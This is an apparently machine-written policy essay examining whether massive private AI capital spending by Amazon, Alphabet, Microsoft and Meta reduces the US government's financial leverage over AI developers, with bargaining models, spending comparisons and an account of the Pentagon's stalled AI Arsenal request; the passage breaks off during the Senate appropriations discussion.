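# Whether Private AI Capital Spending Weakens the US Government's Financial Hold over AI Developers

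## How public money can give a government control over a company

Governments get companies to do things partly by ordering them to and partly by paying them. A state's financial leverage is its ability to change what a company does by giving, withholding or withdrawing money. In the United States, this leverage developed alongside Cold War technologies, when federal agencies bought much of the country's research and could specify what they wanted in return. Private investors and a handful of very large companies now pay for almost all AI development, and it is unclear what a government can still obtain by offering money to firms that already have so much.

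The federal government's share of American research and development funding fell from 67% in 1964 to 18% in 2022, while business's share rose from 31% to 75%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Part of the shift came from growth in business research, but federal funding also shrank relative to the economy, from 1.86% of GDP to 0.63%, and NCSES put it at 0.63% again for 2024. In the mid-1960s, the federal government paid for two thirds of the research done by electrical equipment companies, a group that included IBM, AT&T and General Electric, according to Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026).

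The imbalance is even greater in AI. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. Much of the private money is now capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and power equipment. Angelo (2026), in *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors*, reported the February forecast of 2026 capex for the biggest technology companies, which has since risen to between $720 and $740 billion. The public counterpart is the appropriation, a law in which Congress allows an agency to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. As recently as 2021, a federal commission on AI and national security argued, in a passage that Common Wealth quotes, that even large technology firms would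 not be able to make the necessary investments alone.

Funding a technology does not always give a government control over it. The Pentagon's research agency launched Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, but this did not give Washington a say in the companies that later grew rich on it. In nuclear power, by contrast, private firms may operate only under strict regulation, and none may develop a weapon, regardless of who pays. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes from such cases that states have brought under their authority every dual-use technology (one with both civil and military uses) that matters to their power, whether its origins were public or private. This claim covers only national security applications. A state may decide how its army uses a technology but have no say in what the maker sells to everyone else.

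*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) defines power between states and AI firms as the ability to influence, constrain or enable the other's actions. By that definition, a government exercises power when it gives a company a tax credit that helps it build sooner, even if the company already wanted to build. Control is narrower, because a government controls a company only to the extent that the company does what the government wants when the company would have preferred to do otherwise. This is closer to the sociologist Max Weber's older notion, which the paper also cites, of carrying out one's will despite resistance.

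Public money can give a government control over what a company builds, such as a version of its model for classified networks, over whom it serves, or over whether it may train or release a new model at all. Boeing, for example, can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it can sell airliners to whomever it likes. These kinds of control differ enormously in price. A government might easily buy an extra product, which takes some engineers' time, but have no hope of buying a veto over releases, which would put the whole business at the government's discretion.

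### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that private wealth has weakened Washington's hold over AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can be put like this:

1. Public money gives a government control over a company only if the company needs the money.
2. Developers can get ample money from private sources.
3. Any sum that Congress is likely to appropriate is small beside what private sources supply.
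4. Therefore public money will not give the US government control over developers.
5. Therefore, if the government is to have control, it must come from something else, such as permits, electricity, contracts or coercion.

The argument's opening premise is false as stated, although the argument looks sound and much commentary assumes something like it. People who don't need money still take well-paid jobs, and rich companies still claim tax credits, because the decision depends on what they would get and what they would have to give in return.

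### When a company accepts terms

Conditional funding is public money that a recipient gets only by accepting stated terms. A company accepts when the money and the terms together would leave it better off than its outside option, meaning what it can do if it refuses.

In symbols, let *V* be the value to the company of carrying out its plans free of any terms, *G* the government's payment, *C* the cost of the terms in lost profit, and *O* the value of the outside option. Accepting is worth *V* + *G* − *C* and refusing is worth *O*. So the company accepts when

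*G* + (*V* − *O*) > *C*.

The bracketed term is what the company loses by refusing, apart from the grant itself. If a company can refuse and carry on exactly as before, *O* equals *V*, so the bracketed term is zero and the payment alone has to cover the cost of the terms.

Suppose a firm invests $200 billion a year in data centres and expects this year's investment to bring in $240 billion in today's money, a gain of $40 billion. The government offers it a $30 billion grant on condition that it set aside computing capacity for public researchers. If the firm expects this to cost $20 billion, it accepts and comes out $10 billion ahead. If the government asks for more, requiring that officials test every new model and approve its release, and the firm expects the resulting delays to cost $50 billion, it refuses the grant and still builds everything it had planned.

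If investors lose confidence and will supply only $170 billion, while the firm, the grant and the demand for approval stay the same, the firm accepts this time. For simplicity, a data centre programme that is $30 billion short is worth nothing, so refusing would leave the firm with nothing, while accepting leaves it with $20 billion.

| Private money available | Cost of the terms | Value if the firm refuses | Value if it accepts | Choice |
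|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion | Accepts |
| $200 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | Refuses |
| $170 billion | $50 billion | $0 | $20 billion | Accepts |

The firm will accept terms costing up to $30 billion if it has investors and up to $70 billion if it does not. But real projects are rarely all or nothing. If the firm could build a smaller programme worth $25 billion with the money it had, its limit without investors would drop from $70 billion to $45 billion, and it would refuse the approval regime after all. A shortage of capital therefore helps the government only to the extent that the company lacks an acceptable smaller option.

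The $30 billion in the example adds $30 billion to a company's accounts whether it invests $200 billion a year or $2 billion, and its shareholders would like to have it either way. But a rich company can survive refusing the money, and accepting the government's terms tends to cost it more. Suppose that a rule about releases takes 5% off the value of any company that accepts it. The rule costs $10 billion at a company worth $200 billion and $50 billion at a company worth $1 trillion, so a $30 billion grant is enough to get the smaller company to accept the rule but not the larger one. The growth of AI firms has therefore made them more expensive to control, even where they want subsidies as much as before.

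The same inequality shows why coercion can substitute for money. Suppose investors return, and the government hints that a firm refusing its terms will have to wait for a connection to the electricity grid, which would cost the firm $25 billion. Refusing is then worth $15 billion to the firm instead of $40 billion, so it will accept terms costing up to $55 billion. That is enough for the approval regime, without the government raising its offer. Singh and Reuel list cutting firms off from state-backed grids, or threatening to, among the ways a state can reassert itself. Companies can in turn threaten to relocate, which improves their outside option if the threat is credible.

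After paying a grant, the government has a hold over the company only while it can reclaim the money or withhold another instalment. But a company that has reorganised itself around a government customer has worse alternatives than it did when it signed the contract. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists dependence on government procurement among the usual ways nationalization begins, along with subsidies and equity stakes. A payment that gives the government little control at first might therefore give it more later, if the company lets its dependence grow.

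The argument's claim that money works only on companies that need it must be weakened. Money can get any company to accept terms that cost it little, but it can secure costly terms only if the sum is large or refusing would hurt the company. The small size of appropriations relative to private spending therefore matters less than it seemed to. In the example, the grant is 15% of the firm's annual investment, but that ratio does not affect the result. An appropriation should be compared with what the terms would cost the company, which nobody publishes and which varies with what the government wants. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the terms worth having, those about whom a developer serves and whether it may proceed, cost more than Congress will pay. That premise is plausible for the largest firms but not self-evident.

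Private money is ample for now, but that could change. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). But the same paper describes the leading developers as commercially fragile, because borrowing has run far ahead of earnings and they depend on continued market confidence. A Schneier on Security essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, considers what should happen if that confidence is lost and proposes that the government run AI as a public utility. In the example's table, a collapse of confidence would move both developers from the second row towards the third.

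### How the state might gain control

Writers who expect the US government to take charge of advanced AI disagree about how it would do so, largely about which part of its bargain with developers it would change.

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and the core researchers will move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud companies, laboratories and government, rather than outright nationalization. As a precedent for such large sums, he cited the spring of 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring the coronavirus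 to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP. If he is right, the premise that appropriations will stay small holds in an ordinary year but would fail in an emergency.

Aschenbrenner's account depends on security more than money. He argues that no private company can protect its models from the full effort of Chinese espionage, and that the discovery of such theft may well trigger the project. The government would then be offering protection that a company cannot buy elsewhere, which would serve the same role in the bargain as cash. The comparison with Boeing is less convincing, because a developer of AI models has customers everywhere and can survive losing the Pentagon's business, whereas a maker of stealth fighters has only one possible buyer at home. As of December 2026, the leading developers remain separate private companies, though the period he named has barely begun.

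Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership instead of nationalization. The United States would lead it, and allied governments and the companies would share the cost. Belfield thinks nationalization is very unlikely because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions, and expropriating them would meet strong legal and political opposition. Since investors already expect a return from frontier AI, Belfield argues, the government would do better to use their money in the project than to replace it. The government would mainly broker the arrangement, secure land, permits and energy quickly, and guard the result. Companies would reach agreement before joining, could raise objections afterwards, and could withdraw at any time.

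A later phase of the plan would restore much of the control lost by letting companies withdraw. If the partnership went well, chip makers could sell the best AI chips preferentially to it, and eventually only to it for a time. A company could still leave, but it would then lack the hardware to compete. Belfield calls access to advanced chips a key incentive for taking part. Public funds would help start the scheme, but control over the chip supply would keep companies in it. Belfield also concedes that an allied project is less feasible than a private or national one. The case for the plan may still grow stronger if developers come to want a trillion-dollar computing cluster, which Belfield suggests would probably be beyond any company's means. Private money could then fall short even if markets remained confident.

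Another school of thought expects "soft nationalization" rather than a single project. Its proponents argue that the industry is too large, and too entangled with the rest of Google, Microsoft and Meta, for Washington to take over whole. They expect officials to use many smaller measures as their worries grow, such as reporting duties, security clearances for staff, licences for large training runs, limits on customers, seats on boards, and perhaps a special share that carries a veto. Buying stock is one option among many, and most of the others cost the Treasury little. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a sequence in which the government first gains visibility into developers' work, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and then draws the companies into classified work and directs some of their capacity. The essay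 suggests that the companies would go along because they need official help with chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets.

The number of instruments the government has doesn't show how strong they are. Each needs a legal basis, and a company that finds the terms intolerable may publicly refuse them, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted its model Claude without the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review also points out that the more discretion Washington claims over American models, the more attractive openly available models become abroad, particularly Chinese ones. Still, this account fits the bargaining condition better than a giant appropriation does, because the instruments affect a company's outside option, meaning what it can expect if it refuses, and the government can change that without outspending anyone.

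The remaining position is that the state has not lost its hold. Brian J. Chen, in *The Big AI State* (2026), a brief for the research institute Data & Society, rejects the common description of the Trump administration's AI policy as deregulation. Chen argues that the federal government is using "extraordinary power" over the industry by waiving environmental reviews, opening federal land to data centres, financing exports of American AI and buying stakes in suppliers of chips and minerals. Chen accepts much of the opposing argument's premises, including that data centres have no shortage of private capital and that the public sums are so far modest. In Chen's account, government aid makes returns on private investment more certain. Chen objects that officials have chosen to use this power to benefit the companies when it could serve workers and the public.

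Helping a company does not in itself give the government control over it. Waiving a review shows that the state has something the company wants, but officials gain control only if they attach terms to the waiver, which they have mostly declined to do. The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor production, came with conditions such as child care for workers; the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 rejects such "extraneous policy requirements". In the same month the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, the largest American producer of rare earths, and became its biggest shareholder with 15%. It added a $150 million construction loan, a guaranteed minimum price for some products, and a promise to buy the output of a new magnet plant for ten years at double the market rate. A company receiving all this would presumably have accepted many conditions.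 According to Chen, the government obtained only one restraint on the company's conduct, a ban on buying back its own shares, although officials could still press a company informally by threatening to sell their stake.

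## Private AI investment and federal AI spending compared

The argument assumes that developers can get plenty of money privately and that Congress is likely to appropriate little by comparison. Private investment is fairly easy to establish because listed companies publish what they invest. Federal AI spending has no budget line of its own, so any total depends on what its compiler counted.

### What four companies are investing

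Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) are the main hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing. Analysts usually count Meta with them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the four companies' results each quarter, puts their capital spending for the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion. That is 84% more than a year earlier and nearly as much as they spent in all of 2024.

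| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The forecasts, which investors call guidance, come from the companies themselves. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave the $170 billion figure on a call with analysts. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion in October, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter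 to meet its plan.

Amazon spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, over the latest twelve months covered by its third-quarter earnings release (Amazon, 2026), up from $115.9 billion over the previous twelve months. The company says the increase went primarily into AI. Both totals are operating cash flow minus free cash flow, which is the cash left after these purchases. In the latest period, operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion.

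Amazon's quarterly figure depends slightly on the accounting. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. A Chinese account of the earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), gives $75.9 billion, which would lower the four-company total to about $207 billion. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with federal spending.

In January the same four companies' plans came to about $640 billion, so they have added some $90 billion since. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now spend more than the cash their businesses bring in, though Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

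Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", according to calls quoted by Fitzgerald. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, and Meta needs to spend at least $49 billion that quarter to reach the bottom of its range. At that pace, each would spend about $200 billion in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst cited by Gerut, expects total capex on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

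### What the federal government spends on AI

The best count of federal AI research spending is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress that adds up spending on computing research across federal agencies. It lists programmes devoted to AI separately from the AI component of programmes mainly about other subjects, such as robotics or the management of large datasets. A full count includes both, because the dedicated programmes alone leave out more than a third of the money.

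| Fiscal year | Dedicated AI research | AI part of other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $2.24 billion | $1.67 billion | $3.91 billion |
| 2025, estimated | $2.36 billion | $1.83 billion | $4.19 billion |
| 2026, requested | $1.83 billion | $0.99 billion | $2.82 billion |

The last row shows President Trump's May 2025 request, which was a third less than the year before. It does not show what Congress then appropriated, and the National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to invest more than they requested. The 2025 estimate is the safer annual figure because it is based on appropriations Congress had enacted.

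The largest funder in 2025 was the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency, with about $1.26 billion. The Pentagon, including its research agency DARPA, had about $0.85 billion. Subtracting the Pentagon's share from the total leaves $3.3 billion, which matches the nondefense figure that Segal compared with private investment. The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation together account for half of the total, and they mostly support scientists at universities. Most of this money therefore gives Washington no hold over companies like OpenAI, which aren't being offered it. The Council says federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments".

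Contracts are closer to the kind of money that might influence a developer. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), counts 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The government had obligated, or legally committed itself to pay, $7.2 billion under these contracts. Their value could reach $91.8 billion if agencies ordered everything the terms allow. The Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of that potential value, which leaves about $1 billion for all civilian agencies combined.

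Most of the $91.8 billion in potential value lies in contracts that set a ceiling and let an agency price each order separately, without requiring it to spend the full amount. So far the government has committed $7.2 billion, or about 8% of the potential value. A ceiling can still give officials some hold over a contractor that hopes for further orders, since refusing a request might put those orders at risk. Large, established vendors now dominate the contract totals, so much of any influence these ceilings provide is over companies that already depend on government work.

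The keyword method can undercount or overcount AI spending. It misses a cloud computing contract if the description doesn't mention AI, even when an agency buys the service to run AI models. If the description of a general computer services contract does mention AI, the method counts the contract's full value, even when little of the work involves AI. Because the potential value is so concentrated in one department, a few very large contracts of this second kind could account for much of the total.

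Denford and colleagues also report that obligations rose by 966%, or nearly elevenfold, from their previous study, but the previous set covered about twenty months and the new one about thirty. On an annual basis, obligations rose about sevenfold, from roughly $0.4 billion to $2.9 billion. Some of the study's subtotals are also inconsistent. For example, it lists 657 defence contracts in the 2024 set, although that set contained 489 contracts in all. The headline sums are good enough to establish an order of magnitude, but not a more precise figure.

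### Calculating the ratio

The $7.2 billion in federal contracts covers two and a half years, which is about $2.9 billion a year. Adding the $4.2 billion for research brings the annual federal total to about $7.1 billion. The midpoint of the four companies' guidance for 2026 is $730 billion, about 100 times the federal total.

US GDP in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion. The companies' capex is about 2.3% of that, and the federal total is about 0.02%. If the GDP estimate were off by $1 trillion, the capex share would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

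Other choices give quite different ratios:

| Private side | Share of GDP | Federal side, per year | Share of GDP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capex, $730 billion | 2.3% | 2025 research and contract obligations, $7.1 billion | 0.02% | 103 |
| The same | 2.3% | 2026 research request and contract obligations, $5.7 billion | 0.02% | 128 |
| AI investment within the United States, $600 billion | 1.9% | 2025 research and contract obligations, $7.1 billion | 0.02% | 85 |
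| Half of the four companies' capex, $365 billion | 1.1% | The same | 0.02% | 52 |
| Four companies' capex, $730 billion | 2.3% | 2025 research and contract ceilings, $40.9 billion | 0.13% | 18 |

The row with $600 billion gives a US figure, since the companies' capex is worldwide. When Microsoft builds a data centre in Europe, the cost enters its capex but does little for computing in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites projections that AI-related investment in 2026 will exceed $1 trillion worldwide and come close to $600 billion in the United States. Those projections are not limited to the four companies, so the $600 billion isn't simply the domestic part of the $730 billion. It may still be the better number for judging Washington's hold, because American officials can most easily reach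 assets on American soil.

Not all capex is for AI, either. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and some of that serves ordinary computing. The companies don't publish exactly how much of their capex goes to AI. The row that counts only half of it is deliberately severe, since Amazon says AI was the main reason for its increase and Alphabet says the vast majority of its capex supports its AI investments through technical infrastructure.

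The last row uses a high estimate of federal spending, because it counts contract ceilings as if agencies had spent them. Even when halved, private capex is still nine times larger than that estimate.

Classified spending is harder to count because the published accounts omit it. The Council's supplement lists IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, as a participant but does not include it in the budget tables. The government does publish a total for intelligence spending, which has been a little over $100 billion in recent years. If a tenth of that went to AI, the federal total would rise to about $17 billion and the ratio of private to federal spending would fall to 43. For federal spending to match private investment, classified AI spending would have to be several times larger than the entire declared intelligence budget.

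Private and federal spending also buy different things. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres that can last for decades. Federal research grants pay mainly for people's time, which the government has to pay for again the next year. Comparing annual spending therefore overstates the difference in what each side uses up in a year, although it is a fair measure of how much new money each can commit.

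Another problem for judging control is that the company that pays for a data centre is often not the one that trains a model in it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from others, so a large part of Amazon's or Microsoft's capex reaches them as a service they must pay for. A government that wanted to influence Anthropic would therefore not have to spend more than Amazon invests, and it could also work through Amazon as Anthropic's supplier.

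### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The government's past spending on large projects is one guide to whether public money could plausibly narrow the gap. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in total, or $35 billion to $40 billion in today's prices. Meta's capex in the third quarter alone nearly matched the inflation-adjusted figure. The project's spending peaked in fiscal 1944 at about $940 million, or 0.4% of a GDP of about $220 billion. Spending on the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the moon, peaked in 1966 at about $3 billion, also close to 0.4% of GDP. Aschenbrenner used the same share for both programmes in his 2024 comparison.

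| Peak year | Cost at the time | In today's prices | Share of GDP | Same share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.94 billion | about $18 billion | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| Apollo, 1966 | $3 billion | about $30 billion | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| Four companies' capex, 2026 | $730 billion | $730 billion | 2.3% | $730 billion |

Adjusted only for inflation, the four companies' investment in 2026 is about 40 times what the Manhattan Project cost at its peak and about 24 times what Apollo did. Share of GDP is a better measure of effort, because the economy was much smaller then. By that measure, the companies' investment is five to six times as large as either programme. NASA's whole budget, which covered far more than Apollo, peaked at about 0.7% of GDP, less than a third of the companies' present share.

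An AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would therefore cost about $130 billion a year. That is 18 times what the government now spends on AI research and contracts, but less than a fifth of what the four companies are investing. The country could afford it, since private firms are already directing labour, equipment and electricity worth several times that amount into data centres, and the federal government spends around $7 trillion a year. But money might not be the immediate constraint. Chips and data centre capacity are already scarce, so a sudden public programme would compete with the companies for the same equipment, and some of the $130 billion would be absorbed by higher prices.

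Whether Congress would vote for such a sum is a separate question. Most members funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was, because the War Department hid the money in larger appropriations during World War II. Apollo had open support, but its funding fell after 1966, three years before the first moon landing. The clearest recent comparison is the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for semiconductors over five years, or about $10 billion a year. The administration asked for a cut in funding for AI research. An appropriation of $10 billion or $20 billion a year seems plausible in ordinary politics if lawmakers come to see AI as a strategic industry. An appropriation of $130 billion would probably require an emergency, such as a war or the theft of a frontier model, and the funding might not outlast it.

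Amazon Web Services made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $71 billion a year at that rate. A government condition that reduced this profit by a tenth would cost Amazon about $7 billion a year, as much as the entire federal total for AI. Even if the government redirected all of its AI research money and contracts to Amazon, it could barely cover the loss.

A $130 billion programme, by contrast, would offer each of the four companies about $32 billion a year if shared equally. That is close to the grant in the earlier example, which secured computing capacity for public researchers but no say over releases. A programme that matched the Manhattan Project only in financial terms might therefore secure a good deal of computing and cooperation without gaining the government a veto.

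### Who owns the computers

The difference in spending has also changed who owns AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. To qualify, a system had to contain chips suited to training AI, stand on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. Companies held less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share, which includes systems owned by governments and universities, fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with mixed ownership or substantial government funding made up the rest.

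In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the developer xAI. Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion, more than a year of federal AI research funding. The performance of the best private systems grew 2.7-fold each year, compared with 1.9-fold for the best public ones. At those rates, the private lead doubles about every two years.

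The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and one large addition could change the shares noticeably. Pilz and colleagues still regard the shift to private ownership as robust, and the likely bias strengthens their finding. Governments tend to disclose their supercomputers while companies often don't, so the true public share is probably lower than 15%. The data also stop in March 2025, before most of the investment described above. The four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the private share has very likely risen further.

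Public agencies can rent private machines through cloud services, which for many purposes is cheaper and quicker than building their own. But an agency that rents must accept the owner's terms or negotiate better ones. Owning a machine lets an agency decide what runs on it, so the government has a reason to buy computers even if it cannot match the industry's total. The Pentagon has asked for AI supercomputers of its own.

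The government could far more easily afford a single leading AI computer than match the whole industry's spending. Pilz and colleagues extend the trend in their data to estimate that the leading system's hardware costs about $14 billion in mid-2026, twice the present federal total for AI but within the range that Congress has approved for semiconductors. On the same trend, the hardware would cost $200 billion by 2030, excluding the building. That is more than a year's spending on an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

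## The Pentagon's request for its own AI supercomputers

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, a programme to build secure data centres and fill them with government-owned AI supercomputers. The request is about four times what the federal government spends in a year on AI research and contracts, so how Congress responds is useful evidence of how far public money might go towards matching private investment.

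The military now pays for small, scattered clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). The Department of War's (the administration's name for the Defense Department) *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) propose replacing these with an organised set of data centres. The department would build at several sites at once, to the security standard required for handling sensitive intelligence, and then install a first fleet of GPUs and supercomputers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes a Pentagon official who described the aim as "government-owned AI infrastructure to maximize federal buying power". The official also said that the computers would support AI across the federal government, not just the military.

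### One request under several names

The figures in press reports on the request can't simply be added together. DefenseScoop reported $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* described a $4.2 billion line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which had received nothing in earlier years. Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) listed $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal". These add up to $79.7 billion, more than the $58.5 billion Washington Technology gives for all the AI in the Pentagon's request.

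The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that the AI Arsenal and the $4.2 billion line are separate purchases within the $46 billion. The rest of the $46 billion is operating money for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks.

| Part of the request | Who would spend it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal: secure data centres, GPUs and supercomputers | Office of the Secretary | $29.5 billion |
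| Equipment to support AI systems | DISA | $4.2 billion |
| Operations and maintenance | DISA | $12.3 billion |
| Total for sovereign AI infrastructure | | $46.0 billion |

Two other figures in circulation differ slightly from these. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA’s Expanding Budget* puts the operating money at $12.4 billion, apparently because it includes $85 million to repair DISA's buildings. The other figure, $30.5 billion for the Secretary's equipment account, is the AI Arsenal plus $1 billion for a new Pentagon investment fund.

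The department's overview provides for investment in facilities that contractors would own and operate, although the word "sovereign" suggests that the government would own everything and Federal Budget IQ quotes the department's description of a "government-owned and operated AI ecosystem". The overview gives no figure for the contractor-owned facilities, so the government-owned share of the $46 billion could be well below the total.

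### Thirteen days of private investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested $210.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.28 billion a day. At that rate, they would match the AI Arsenal's entire $29.5 billion budget in 12.9 days and the full $46 billion in 20 days.

The request looks larger when compared with the cost of a single supercomputer. If the Pentagon spent about 65% of the money on servers and networking, as Alphabet does, that would come to $19 billion. Pilz and colleagues' trend implies that the hardware for the leading AI supercomputer would cost about $14 billion in mid-2026. The AI Arsenal could therefore pay for one such machine and have about $5 billion left over, unless the extra security took too much of the budget.

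However, the department does not plan to concentrate its money that way. Its overview describes a "strategic training core", but also regional centres in the United States and abroad, some beside the military's combatant commands, and computers in containers for use in the field. Spreading out its computers makes sense for an organisation that has to process intelligence in many places, but it means the government would probably end up with several useful systems and none that rivals the largest private ones.

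The computers would also need replacing after about six years, and the department's regular plans include no money for that. Those plans allot between $135 million and $438 million a year to the whole equipment account from 2028 to 2031. For 2027, they list $0 for an item called AI Arsenal Strategy Development. Funding for the computers depended on a single payment that Congress would have to make outside the regular defence budget.

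### How the request stalled in Congress

Congress funds most of the Pentagon's work through annual appropriations, which in practice need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some support from the minority party. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration asked for about $1.1 trillion this way. It sought another $350 billion, including all $46 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* that the White House chose reconciliation to fund Republican priorities without having to give Democrats matching increases for civilian programmes.

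The method had worked in July 2025, when a reconciliation law gave defence about $157 billion. Congress passed another in June 2026, but it put $70 billion into immigration enforcement and border security and nothing into defence, so the Pentagon's money would have to wait for a third bill. *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reports that the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, both senior appropriators, doubted that month that a third would pass. Meanwhile, the White House issued two directives within two weeks in June that *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) counts among the most ambitious on AI in American history.

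Before either chamber can use reconciliation, both must agree on a budget resolution that sets the sums. In July the House passed one with $60 billion for defence and $13 billion for intelligence, about a fifth of what the administration wanted. Defence hawks in the Senate thought this far too little (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). Senators worried about the deficit wanted spending cuts to pay for it. Others disliked the voter identification measures the House had attached, or didn't want such a vote just before the midterm elections. The Senate put off its own resolution until after the August recess.

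The smaller bill would have done little for the AI Arsenal even if it had passed. The United States was at war with Iran, and McDougal, in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, expected the $60 billion to go mainly to war costs, particularly replacing munitions. The administration's separate request for war funding mentioned advanced computing only as part of a group of items, including drones and satellites, that totaled almost $12 billion. McDougal listed the equipment account containing the AI Arsenal among those that would lose the most if reconciliation failed.

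By mid-November the $350 billion bill had effectively failed. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought any bill that survived would have to be much smaller and deal with the costs of Venezuela and Iran. Two days later Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, told reporters that Congress was out of time for reconciliation. He expected the final defence budget to be closer to $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

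### What the Senate committee rescued

The Senate Appropriations Committee tried to save part of the request by funding it through the regular budget. Its summary of the November bill, *Defense, 2027*, says that nearly $69 billion of the bill's funding was originally in the reconciliation request.

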